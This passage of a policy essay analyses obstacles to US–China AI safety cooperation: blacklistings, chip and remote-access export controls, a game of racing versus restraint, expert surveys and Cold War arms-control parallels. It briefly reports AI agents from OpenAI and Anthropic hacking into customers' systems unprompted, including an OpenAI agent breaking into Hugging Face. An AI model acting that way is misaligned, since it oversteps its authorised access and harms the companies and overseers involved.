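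Listing a company hardly affects information exchanges, an incident channel or a declared norm, because these are matters for governments. Common testing standards are harder, because the most useful tests are often unpublished. If American testers found that a listed company's model could help make a pathogen, they could probably tell the company so, but might need a licence to explain in detail how they found out. Commerce could solve this with a general licence for safety testing, much as it solved a similar problem for standards bodies. It would then have to defend allowing even limited technical help to companies it had accused of helping to repress Uyghurs.

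### Which Chinese developers are listed today

A common testing system would be of little use unless it covered the companies that make China's most capable models. The table shows the status of some of the main candidates under sanctions and export controls in early December 2026.

| Organisation | On the Entity List? | American complaint |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek | Since October 2019 | Abuses in Xinjiang |
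| Huawei | Since May 2019 | Breaking sanctions on Iran |
| Zhipu | Since January 2025 | Helping to modernise China's military |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Since March 2025 | Developing AI for military use |
| Alibaba | Only its Singapore unit, Apex, since November 2026 | Risk of diverting restricted chips |
| DeepSeek | No, though an official panel has approved it | Helping China's military and intelligence services |
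| Moonshot | Not known to be | None stated |

The three companies listed over Xinjiang are no longer among the leaders in language models, so those listings would probably obstruct common testing less than the ones Washington has justified on military grounds. Two of the military listings have made it harder to share methods with two of the Chinese organisations that had shown the most interest in them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen developers to sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Commerce listed it eight months later. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the other organisation, helped to organise the March 2024 Track II meeting in Beijing at which scientists proposed red lines for AI. Commerce may still have had good reasons in both cases, since an organisation can care about safety and also work for the army.

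DeepSeek is the most important open case. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others to the blacklist in 2025, but the administration held off because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. The wish for good relations has so far kept at least one company that a joint system would need off the blacklist, but that company could be added if relations become less of a priority.

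Alibaba became more exposed to US restrictions in November, when the Commerce Department blacklisted its Singapore unit, Apex, together with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous", denies diverting any restricted chips and says it will "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). American testers can still deal with the parent company, though their lawyers will presumably review those dealings more closely.

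American restrictions are also spreading beyond the Entity List. In October 2026 the US government told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. The same month, the State Department sanctioned five companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), an Associated Press report, identifies one of the five as MiraclePlus, a start-up funding programme that had invested in Ding's company.

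Beijing also restricts American organisations. In December 2025 it sanctioned 20 American defence companies over the $11 billion arms package for Taiwan. In June 2026, after the United States added more Chinese companies to its list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military, Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including drone makers and two rare-earth companies (Xinhua, 2026, *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list*). None of the ten develops leading AI models, so for now the legal barriers to common testing are mostly American, and Washington could remove them on its own.

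### The chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

The chip controls apply to all of China, whether or not Commerce has accused a particular buyer of anything. The first, in October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machinery, and limited the help Americans could give certain Chinese factories. They took effect in stages over that month, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule published in the Federal Register, justifies the controls on the grounds that these products enable "military modernization", including the development of weapons of mass destruction, and "human rights abuses".

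The chip controls do not match their human rights rationale very well. The Commerce Department set the limits by computing power, so they did not cover the graphics cards in the Yanqi school's face recognition system. C4ADS calls this a "critical gap" and recommends adding China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List and checking where dual-use exports end up after delivery. Those measures would target the people running the surveillance, while the chip controls mainly affect companies that train large models. Very few of those companies have anything to do with Xinjiang.

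The US has since both tightened and loosened the controls. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell just within the 2022 limits, and the Biden administration tightened the limits a year later to cover them. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had blocked sales to China of an even weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

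Trump has gone no further since, and Bessent called this limit a "very firm line", according to AsiaOne. It is hard to see a settled principle in this history. If the H200 is too dangerous for the Chinese military to have, a payment to the US Treasury does not reduce the danger, so Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that at least some of the controls are for sale.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

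Chinese companies could also rent time in data centres abroad on chips they could not buy. The US Commerce Department moved to stop this on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it calculates with. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Leading developers train their models on many times that number.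 Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule exempts American companies that file monthly reports, as well as systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media.

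The stated aim has also broadened since 2022. The restrictions are meant to stop companies from "countries of concern" using American chips to train advanced AI models, according to the text quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. That aim covers civilian models, such as a hospital's, as well as military ones. Morrison Foerster likewise describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit China's ability to develop the most advanced AI for both military and civilian purposes.

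The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) contains the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also chosen to lead the AI talks with China, so his department wrote a rule to limit Chinese AI in the same month that it was due to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. He may see no conflict between the two tasks, but people in Beijing could reasonably connect them.

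The rule could help joint governance in one respect, by producing information that inspectors would need to check an agreed limit on training. Data centres abroad must now find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Washington is collecting this information to keep Chinese companies out, but could later use it to check what those companies were doing.

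### China's charge of containment

Beijing complains that American officials use "security" as an excuse to slow China's development, and that AI safety may be the next excuse. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites such a warning, issued before the September talks by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. In a July speech, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

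The complaint that the chip controls are meant to contain China is largely correct. In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The stated aim of the November 2026 rule is to hinder Chinese AI training. American officials can fairly defend this containment on the grounds that keeping powerful AI from a rival's military is a legitimate goal, and that they can't do so while selling it to everyone else in the country.

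The further claim that safety talks are themselves a form of containment has much less support. The September texts impose no limit on Chinese AI, and Bessent's agenda for November was to exchange practices. Beijing has more reason to suspect verified limits than the forms of governance now under discussion, because a cap on training could preserve the American lead.

Chinese officials have so far complained about the controls without leaving the talks. After the October ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies, China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington withdraw the measure, but also said it hoped Washington would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism" (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*). On 17 November the foreign ministry called the new chip rule economic coercion and said it ran "counter to the common understandings reached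 by the two sides" (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

Two days later Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen, where, according to Bessent, they reached their understanding on military AI. Export controls evidently do not prevent the two governments from declaring norms, at least while Beijing wants a trade deal. Their effect on the dialogue is less clear. If the November exchange was delayed, the new chip rule is a plausible reason, but neither government has cited it.

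Washington has also delayed controls to protect relations with China. Bessent said in November that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News. Together with the decision on DeepSeek, this suggests that Beijing's displeasure has influenced American controls more than those controls have influenced Beijing's willingness to talk.

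### Should Washington trade controls for safety?

Beijing wants the controls loosened and Washington wants safer Chinese AI, so an exchange is an obvious idea. The United States might license better chips, allow Chinese companies to rent more computing power abroad, or take a company off the Entity List. In return, China might require its developers to run agreed tests before release and publish the results, or accept inspections of large training runs.

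Only five of China's ten leading AI developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year, according to research cited by Thorbecke from Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China.

The controls provide an uncertain amount of leverage. Chinese companies have ordered so few H200s that permission to buy more would be worth little. But they clearly want the best chips. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, which rented computing power to Chinese customers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the country's developers as under sudden pressure from the new rule and American competitors. A likely explanation is that the government wants China to make its own chips, while the companies want whatever works best today. If so, Washington has more leverage over Alibaba than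 over Xi, who would have to agree to inspections.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, rejects the exchange altogether. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that the safety of advanced AI is a complex, changing problem, so progress depends on a "genuine and sustained desire" to solve it. He expects a government that works on safety only as a concession to a rival to do so half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want nothing from the talks except looser controls, he writes, the Americans "should walk away". He prefers what he calls AI safety in parallel, in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two compare what they learn. Thorbecke also opposes trading chip access for promises about risks that cross borders.

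Sheehan's argument could extend to Beijing's incentives. If Washington traded chips for safety measures, Beijing would have a reason to withhold measures it would otherwise have taken and offer them later in trade. Chinese regulators already require companies to register and test their models, though Washington has given nothing in return.

The best reply is that only some safety work depends on sincerity. Concessions can't produce a good research programme from people who don't want to do the research. But a company can run a specified test, publish the score and let an inspector into a data centre without any enthusiasm, just as a factory can fit a chimney filter because the law requires it. Governments routinely trade concessions for actions like these. The other side must be able to check the result, though, because a reluctant company might submit a weakened version of its model for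 testing.

Washington has made a similar trade involving a Xinjiang listing. In 2020 the Commerce Department listed a forensic institute belonging to China's Ministry of Public Security over abuses in the region. Beijing said the listing hindered cooperation against fentanyl, which was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Commerce removed the institute in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, and American officials justified the removal by citing China's commitments on drugs. China resumed talks on the subject and in 2024 imposed controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl. Trump nevertheless imposed tariffs in February 2025, saying Beijing was doing far too little.

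The fentanyl case supports both sides. China took specific steps that outsiders could confirm, which is consistent with the reply to Sheehan, but the next US administration thought its efforts half-hearted, as Sheehan would have expected. The case also shows the moral problem with trading away the Xinjiang listings, since the removal did nothing for the people whose treatment had led to the listing. Chip controls would be better to trade because they do so little for Uyghurs.

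Sheehan seems to be right about the present dialogue. Its purpose is to exchange information about risks and tests, and Chinese experts who attended only to obtain chips would have little reason to be frank. Verified limits are different, because Beijing would want something in return for accepting them. Access to computing power is the most natural thing to offer, and without it Beijing would have a good reason to refuse.

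If Washington makes such an offer, rented computing power would be safer to provide than chips. Once a chip is in China, the seller can't take it back, and the buyer can use it to train a more dangerous model after breaking the agreement. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer within minutes and can see roughly how much computing the customer uses. The November rule requires licences for this business but does not ban it, so Commerce could in principle approve customers who accept agreed tests, though there is no sign that it intends to.

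Congress may prevent a president from offering China better chips in return for inspections. ABC News reports that the House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. If Congress had that power, a president could still offer Xi the trade, but Xi would have to consider whether Congress would allow the chips to be delivered.

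## Whether the rivalry would block agreement even without Taiwan and Xinjiang

If both disputes disappeared, Washington and Beijing would probably still refuse verified limits on AI training. Each wants the most capable systems, and a limit that made both countries safer could still leave one further behind. On 29 September 2026, days after agreeing to the incident channel, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese companies do. The United States was ahead, he said, "and I want to keep it that way", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report that does not mention Taiwan or the Uyghurs.

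The rivalry is hard to imagine without Taiwan, because much of the military competition consists of preparing for a war over the island. A settlement there would probably make both governments less afraid of each other's military AI. But they would still compete for markets, influence and the lead in a technology that both regard as a source of power.

### Why a shared benefit may not be enough

A government that cares only about absolute gains will accept any agreement that leaves it better off, but one that cares about relative gains may reject it if its rival would gain more. Suppose the two countries exchanged safety methods that prevented accidents in both, but saved Chinese developers two years of research and American developers only two months. Washington would benefit but might still refuse, since Beijing could use the time it saved to catch up.

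Relative gains matter most when one side could later use its advantage against the other. Both governments worry about who would benefit more from a rule on AI, because a better model might also mean better weapons or cyberattacks. They don't worry much about this with a rule against collisions at sea.

### A game of racing and restraint

Suppose each government has to choose between racing to build more powerful AI and restraining its development, without knowing what the other will do. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

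| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | United States 4, China 0 | 1 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A settlement over Taiwan would not help, because each government does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back.

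Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because a rushed system might cause an accident that hurt the racer too. Restraint becomes the better response to restraint, though racing is still the better response to racing. The right choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other side will restrain:

- restraining is worth 3*p*;
- racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*.

Restraint pays when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means when *p* is above 50%.

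In this second version, a Taiwan crisis could decide the outcome. Suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that Beijing will restrain, so restraining is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. Chinese ships then begin stopping merchant vessels bound for Taiwan. The officials lower their estimate to 40%, because a government preparing for war would want the best military AI. Restraining is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the United States races, even though nobody has learned anything new about Chinese laboratories. Chinese officials could make the same calculation after a large American arms sale to Taiwan.

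Verification makes restraint less risky. A government that discovers a breach can start racing too, so the cheater gains less and the side that kept its promise loses less. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2, and that inspectors catch half of all breaches early enough for the other side to catch up, in which case each side gets 1. If *p* is the probability that the other side restrains, restraining is worth 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 1.5*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 25%. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

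| Value of racing alone | No verification | Inspectors catch half of breaches | Inspectors catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Restraint never pays | Above 50% | Above 12.5% |
| 2 | Above 50% | Above 25% | Above 10% |

If half of breaches were caught and racing alone were worth 2, the fall from 60% to 40% would no longer end the agreement. Good verification would therefore partly substitute for a settlement over Taiwan, and in the original version of the game it would achieve something a settlement could not.

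The problem gets worse if governments care about relative gains. Suppose each government subtracts half of its rival's score from its own. When an accident would hurt the racer, mutual restraint is now worth 1.5 to each, while racing alone is still worth 2 because the rival gets nothing. Racing is again the better choice whatever the other side does, and restraint can be the better choice only if inspectors catch more than a third of breaches. Two governments could therefore agree that a race is dangerous and still race, if being ahead matters enough to them.

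Real governments make these choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can later punish the other for breaking an agreement. They can also restrain themselves partially instead of completely. But repetition helps less if one side expects to gain a lead so large that the other could never retaliate.

### What the two governments seem to believe

The more seriously a leader takes the danger of accidents, the closer the reward for racing alone falls to 2 rather than 4. There is some evidence for the lower figure. KSL notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had hacked into customers' systems without being told to. But Trump has called the fear that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", so he presumably puts the reward near the top of the scale.

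On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that the Department of Justice was enough of a guardrail, and that China took the same position. His account of China's position was at best incomplete, because hours later Xi stood next to him and called for AI to remain under human control, as Roytburg (2026) reported for Fortune in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

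The Trump administration also resists AI rules that have little to do with China. It has asked the G20, whose members include Japan, Britain and other American allies, not to govern AI, a request that neither Taiwan nor Xinjiang can explain. Some of the American reluctance is better described as opposition to regulation than as rivalry, although the two are hard to separate. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, for example, argued in September that heavy regulation at home would mean losing the race to China.

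This part of the obstacle could weaken without any change in Beijing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Within the administration, Bessent has been more open to cooperation than Trump. In his November speech, he said the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced, according to The Straits Times.

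Xi's beliefs are harder to establish. He devoted one of the four parts of his July speech in Shanghai to safety, but Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda for the AI dialogue by early September, according to Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, so the criticism comes from inside China's policy community. Xi gives up very little by calling for human control while Washington is refusing limits, and nobody has tested whether he would accept inspectors in Chinese data centres.

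Both governments also lack the institutions to negotiate an ambitious agreement. Asia Society argues that neither has institutions that combine the ability to test models with authority over national security. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the most advanced systems while governments make policy and handle crises. The gap may have added to the mismatch between the delegations in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese sent foreign policy experts. Building these institutions would take time even if the two countries were friendly.

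### What thirteen experts told Kimmel

Kimmel's September 2026 survey, in which former officials were very pessimistic about AI talks, also helps identify which subjects the two governments might manage to discuss and which they would not. Seven of the respondents were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues.

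Each person rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, given the many ways such talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The Track II group considered the topics more urgent, and was more optimistic on nearly all of them than the former officials, who put only nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software above 50% for feasibility. On feasibility and value combined, the leading topics were:

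- the danger that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- controls on what models can do in biology;
- risks from non-state groups;
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. Repairing open-source software is less straightforward than its feasibility rating suggests. He notes that a statement of principles might help, but that the repairs themselves require close cooperation.

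The sample is too small to support fine distinctions. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3. The people Kimmel knows, or was referred to, may also share his interest in dialogue more than most. The first group included no former Chinese officials, who might have ranked the topics differently.

Kimmel took the topics partly from news coverage and partly from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, who had looked for subjects on which American and Chinese documents already overlapped. The former officials were therefore pessimistic even though some of the topics had been chosen because agreement on them seemed more likely.

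Kimmel asked respondents to take all the usual causes of failure into account, so the survey does not show what they would expect without the dispute over Taiwan. But a crisis over Taiwan could interrupt talks on any topic, so it does not easily explain why some topics scored so much better than others. The differences probably reflect how far the two governments' interests align and how much each would have to disclose, both of which would still matter if Taiwan's status were settled.

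Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on one or two subjects, which would share information first and attempt closer cooperation later. He also suggests that Washington ask companies and scientists for public comments, as it did when planning the US–China Board of Trade. That would be an inexpensive way to narrow the gap in expertise.

### How much to attempt

#### Safety in parallel

Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible at present, and instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", the most developed plan for cooperating within the rivalry. Each country would do its own safety work for its own reasons, while officials and scientists would warn each other about new dangers and compare tests, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control.

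This avoids the dilemma in the game by choosing measures that benefit a country whatever the other side does. An American company that stops its model from helping terrorists protects Americans even if no Chinese company does the same. Sheehan would also accept some benefit to the rival. He writes that Washington would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

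Sheehan wants American officials to become confident that their Chinese counterparts understand a danger, which experts can often judge from the quality of a conversation. He does not ask either side to trust the other's promises. He also thinks Washington could learn from how China registers and tests models, without copying its controls on speech. In the second version of the game, conversations between experts would give each side better evidence for estimating *p*.

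Sheehan acknowledges that governments can understand a risk without acting on it. His approach would also do little if the main danger comes from the speed of development, because a country that slows down alone will regret it. He accepts that his approach may not be enough, in which case governments would have to adapt quickly.

#### Distrust as a danger in itself

Xiao argues that distrust obstructs talks and makes governments more likely to mistake a technical accident for an attack and retaliate.

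Xiao considers the main obstacles to official progress "less technical than political", since scientists already discuss many of the questions in unofficial meetings. She recommends that governments avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue and protect researchers who attend meetings in good faith from trouble over travel or reputation. In an earlier article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao warned that treating every advance in AI as zero-sum makes cooperation hardest when the two countries need it most.

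She holds Washington more responsible, but she also describes Chinese actions. For example, a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then stopped its staff from using the model. Neither article mentions Taiwan or Xinjiang. That fits the view that the wider rivalry is enough to hinder agreement, although a scholar in Beijing might have other reasons to leave both subjects out.

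The Shenzhen understanding that Bessent announced came three days after a new chip rule, so new restrictions do not always ruin a meeting. They might do more harm to a technical working group, because its members would have to explain to their superiors why they were helping the other side.

#### The fear that talks serve delay

Some American hawks think talks would help China delay. Kimmel says they argue that Beijing has reason to concede very little, and that long negotiations prolong a status quo that suits it. They also point to China's weak enforcement of earlier promises on cyberattacks and trade, and to Chinese companies that copy the abilities of American models by training on those models' answers. Semafor found in May that opinion on the dialogue did not divide neatly along party lines. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former State Department officer, was open to the idea but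 wanted to see the details.

If the hawks are right, we would expect Washington to hold back measures against China while the talks continue. It has held some back, such as the proposed listing of DeepSeek. But it tightened the chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, so the talks have not constrained it very much. The current dialogue also doesn't require Washington to postpone anything. The objection would be stronger against negotiations on a training limit, during which a president might be reluctant to add controls for months or years.

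Kimmel writes that both governments may want to talk without doing anything, either to have something to announce after a difficult summit or to put off binding rules. Trump has said he prefers to leave AI as it is, so a wish to put off rules is at least as plausible in Washington as in Beijing.

#### Binding limits

Other proposals aim at the race itself. One, Plan A, would have the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

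Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a sequence of steps at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The US and China agreed on an alert channel that same week without taking either of the earlier steps.

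Kimmel calls Plan A "wide-eyed". He thinks Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain China, and will hesitate to offer the openness that arms control needs. He is probably right about the next few years. But supporters of binding limits have identified a weakness in every milder proposal, which is that if racing alone really is worth 4, exchanging views will not persuade either government to stop. Effective verification might, which is a good reason to develop verification methods now, even if neither government is willing to accept a limit.

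### Which safety work rivals can share

Relative gains, a concept from theories about states, are also a practical problem for scientists, because the same research can make a model both safer and more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) rates four kinds of joint work for four risks, based on the researchers' own judgements.

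| Joint work | Makes AI more powerful everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
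| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification methods check a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, so they need not reveal anything new about the model. The inspection itself is riskier, since a visitor to a data centre may notice how its security works. A partner could also hide a flaw in the checking software that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

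They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. The aircraft carried only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so the host knew in advance how much the visitors could see. A monitoring device that reported a data centre's total computing, but not its customers or programs, would apply the same idea.

Protocols are written procedures, and agreeing on them mostly means organizing existing knowledge. One suggestion is a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on what to report and to whom. The September incident channel lacks these, and adding them would not give either side a better AI model.

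RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious about technical cooperation and gives examples of how it can go wrong. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of chips. Even a method that only makes AI more reliable may lead a military to use AI in more dangerous settings.

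RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress became much faster. It considers risk management, "red lines" and incident reporting safer subjects. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it.

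These findings create a difficulty for the dialogue, because the two governments' interests align best on weapons risks, which their experts are least able to discuss. Kimmel's respondents favoured talks about models that could help make weapons, and Bessent wants to exchange practices for testing models, but tests for weapons knowledge are among the hardest things to share.

The two governments could still agree on what level of danger should stop a release while each kept its own test questions secret. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes sharing technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system escape human oversight. Such tests would presumably reveal less about weapons, and both governments say they want to keep control of their systems.

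Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American AI safety researchers have written more papers since 2017 with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Companies can also help each other without an agreement. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, safeguards on closed American models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to use them in its defence. Roytburg reports that it turned to an openly available Chinese model instead. The model came from Z.ai, according to Xiao. The US Commerce Department had blacklisted Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu.

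### What the US–Soviet agreements show

The Cold War is the best evidence that rivals can limit their most dangerous technology before they settle their other disputes. At a summit in Moscow in May 1972, President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed agreements that limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Less than three weeks earlier, Nixon had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, while Soviet ships were in port. The Soviet government protested but did not cancel the summit.

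In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union went further, agreeing to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range and to let inspectors watch. The following year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this experiment with helping arms control agreements progress, and it is a good model for AI. Even if the United States and China could not yet agree on a training limit, they could test a monitoring device together in one data centre in each country.

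In the early 1960s the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. The United States did not achieve the same cooperation with China or Pakistan, which RAND attributes partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. With Pakistan, American officials also feared that better locks would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. This is a reason to hold modest talks now, even if they produce nothing binding, so that the experts know each other when the governments need them.

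Several conditions that helped the Cold War negotiators are missing for AI. By 1972, for example, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Moscow had rejected an American plan for international control that would have left the Soviet Union behind. Kimmel sees the same attitude in China's current nuclear policy, and thinks this is a closer parallel to the AI race than successful arms control.

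But the gap in AI may not last. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came so close to the best American models. In May the Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to have comparable capabilities soon. Parity would remove one of Beijing's reasons to refuse a limit, since the limit would no longer keep China in second place. It would also end the lead that Trump wants to preserve, though a president who had lost that lead might race harder to regain it.

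The 1972 US–Soviet arms agreements were also easier to verify than a limit on AI training would be. Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos without permission, but satellite images don't show what a data centre is doing. A training limit would also cost both countries income in peacetime, because a better model can earn its developer billions of dollars, whereas extra missiles earned nothing.

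The Moscow summit suggests that a quarrel over a third territory need not prevent limits when both governments want them and can check compliance. But North Vietnam mattered much less to Moscow than Taiwan does to Beijing, which claims the island as its own. It would be much harder for Xi to overlook American warships breaking a Chinese blockade of Taiwan than it was for Brezhnev to ignore the mines in Haiphong harbour for the sake of a treaty.
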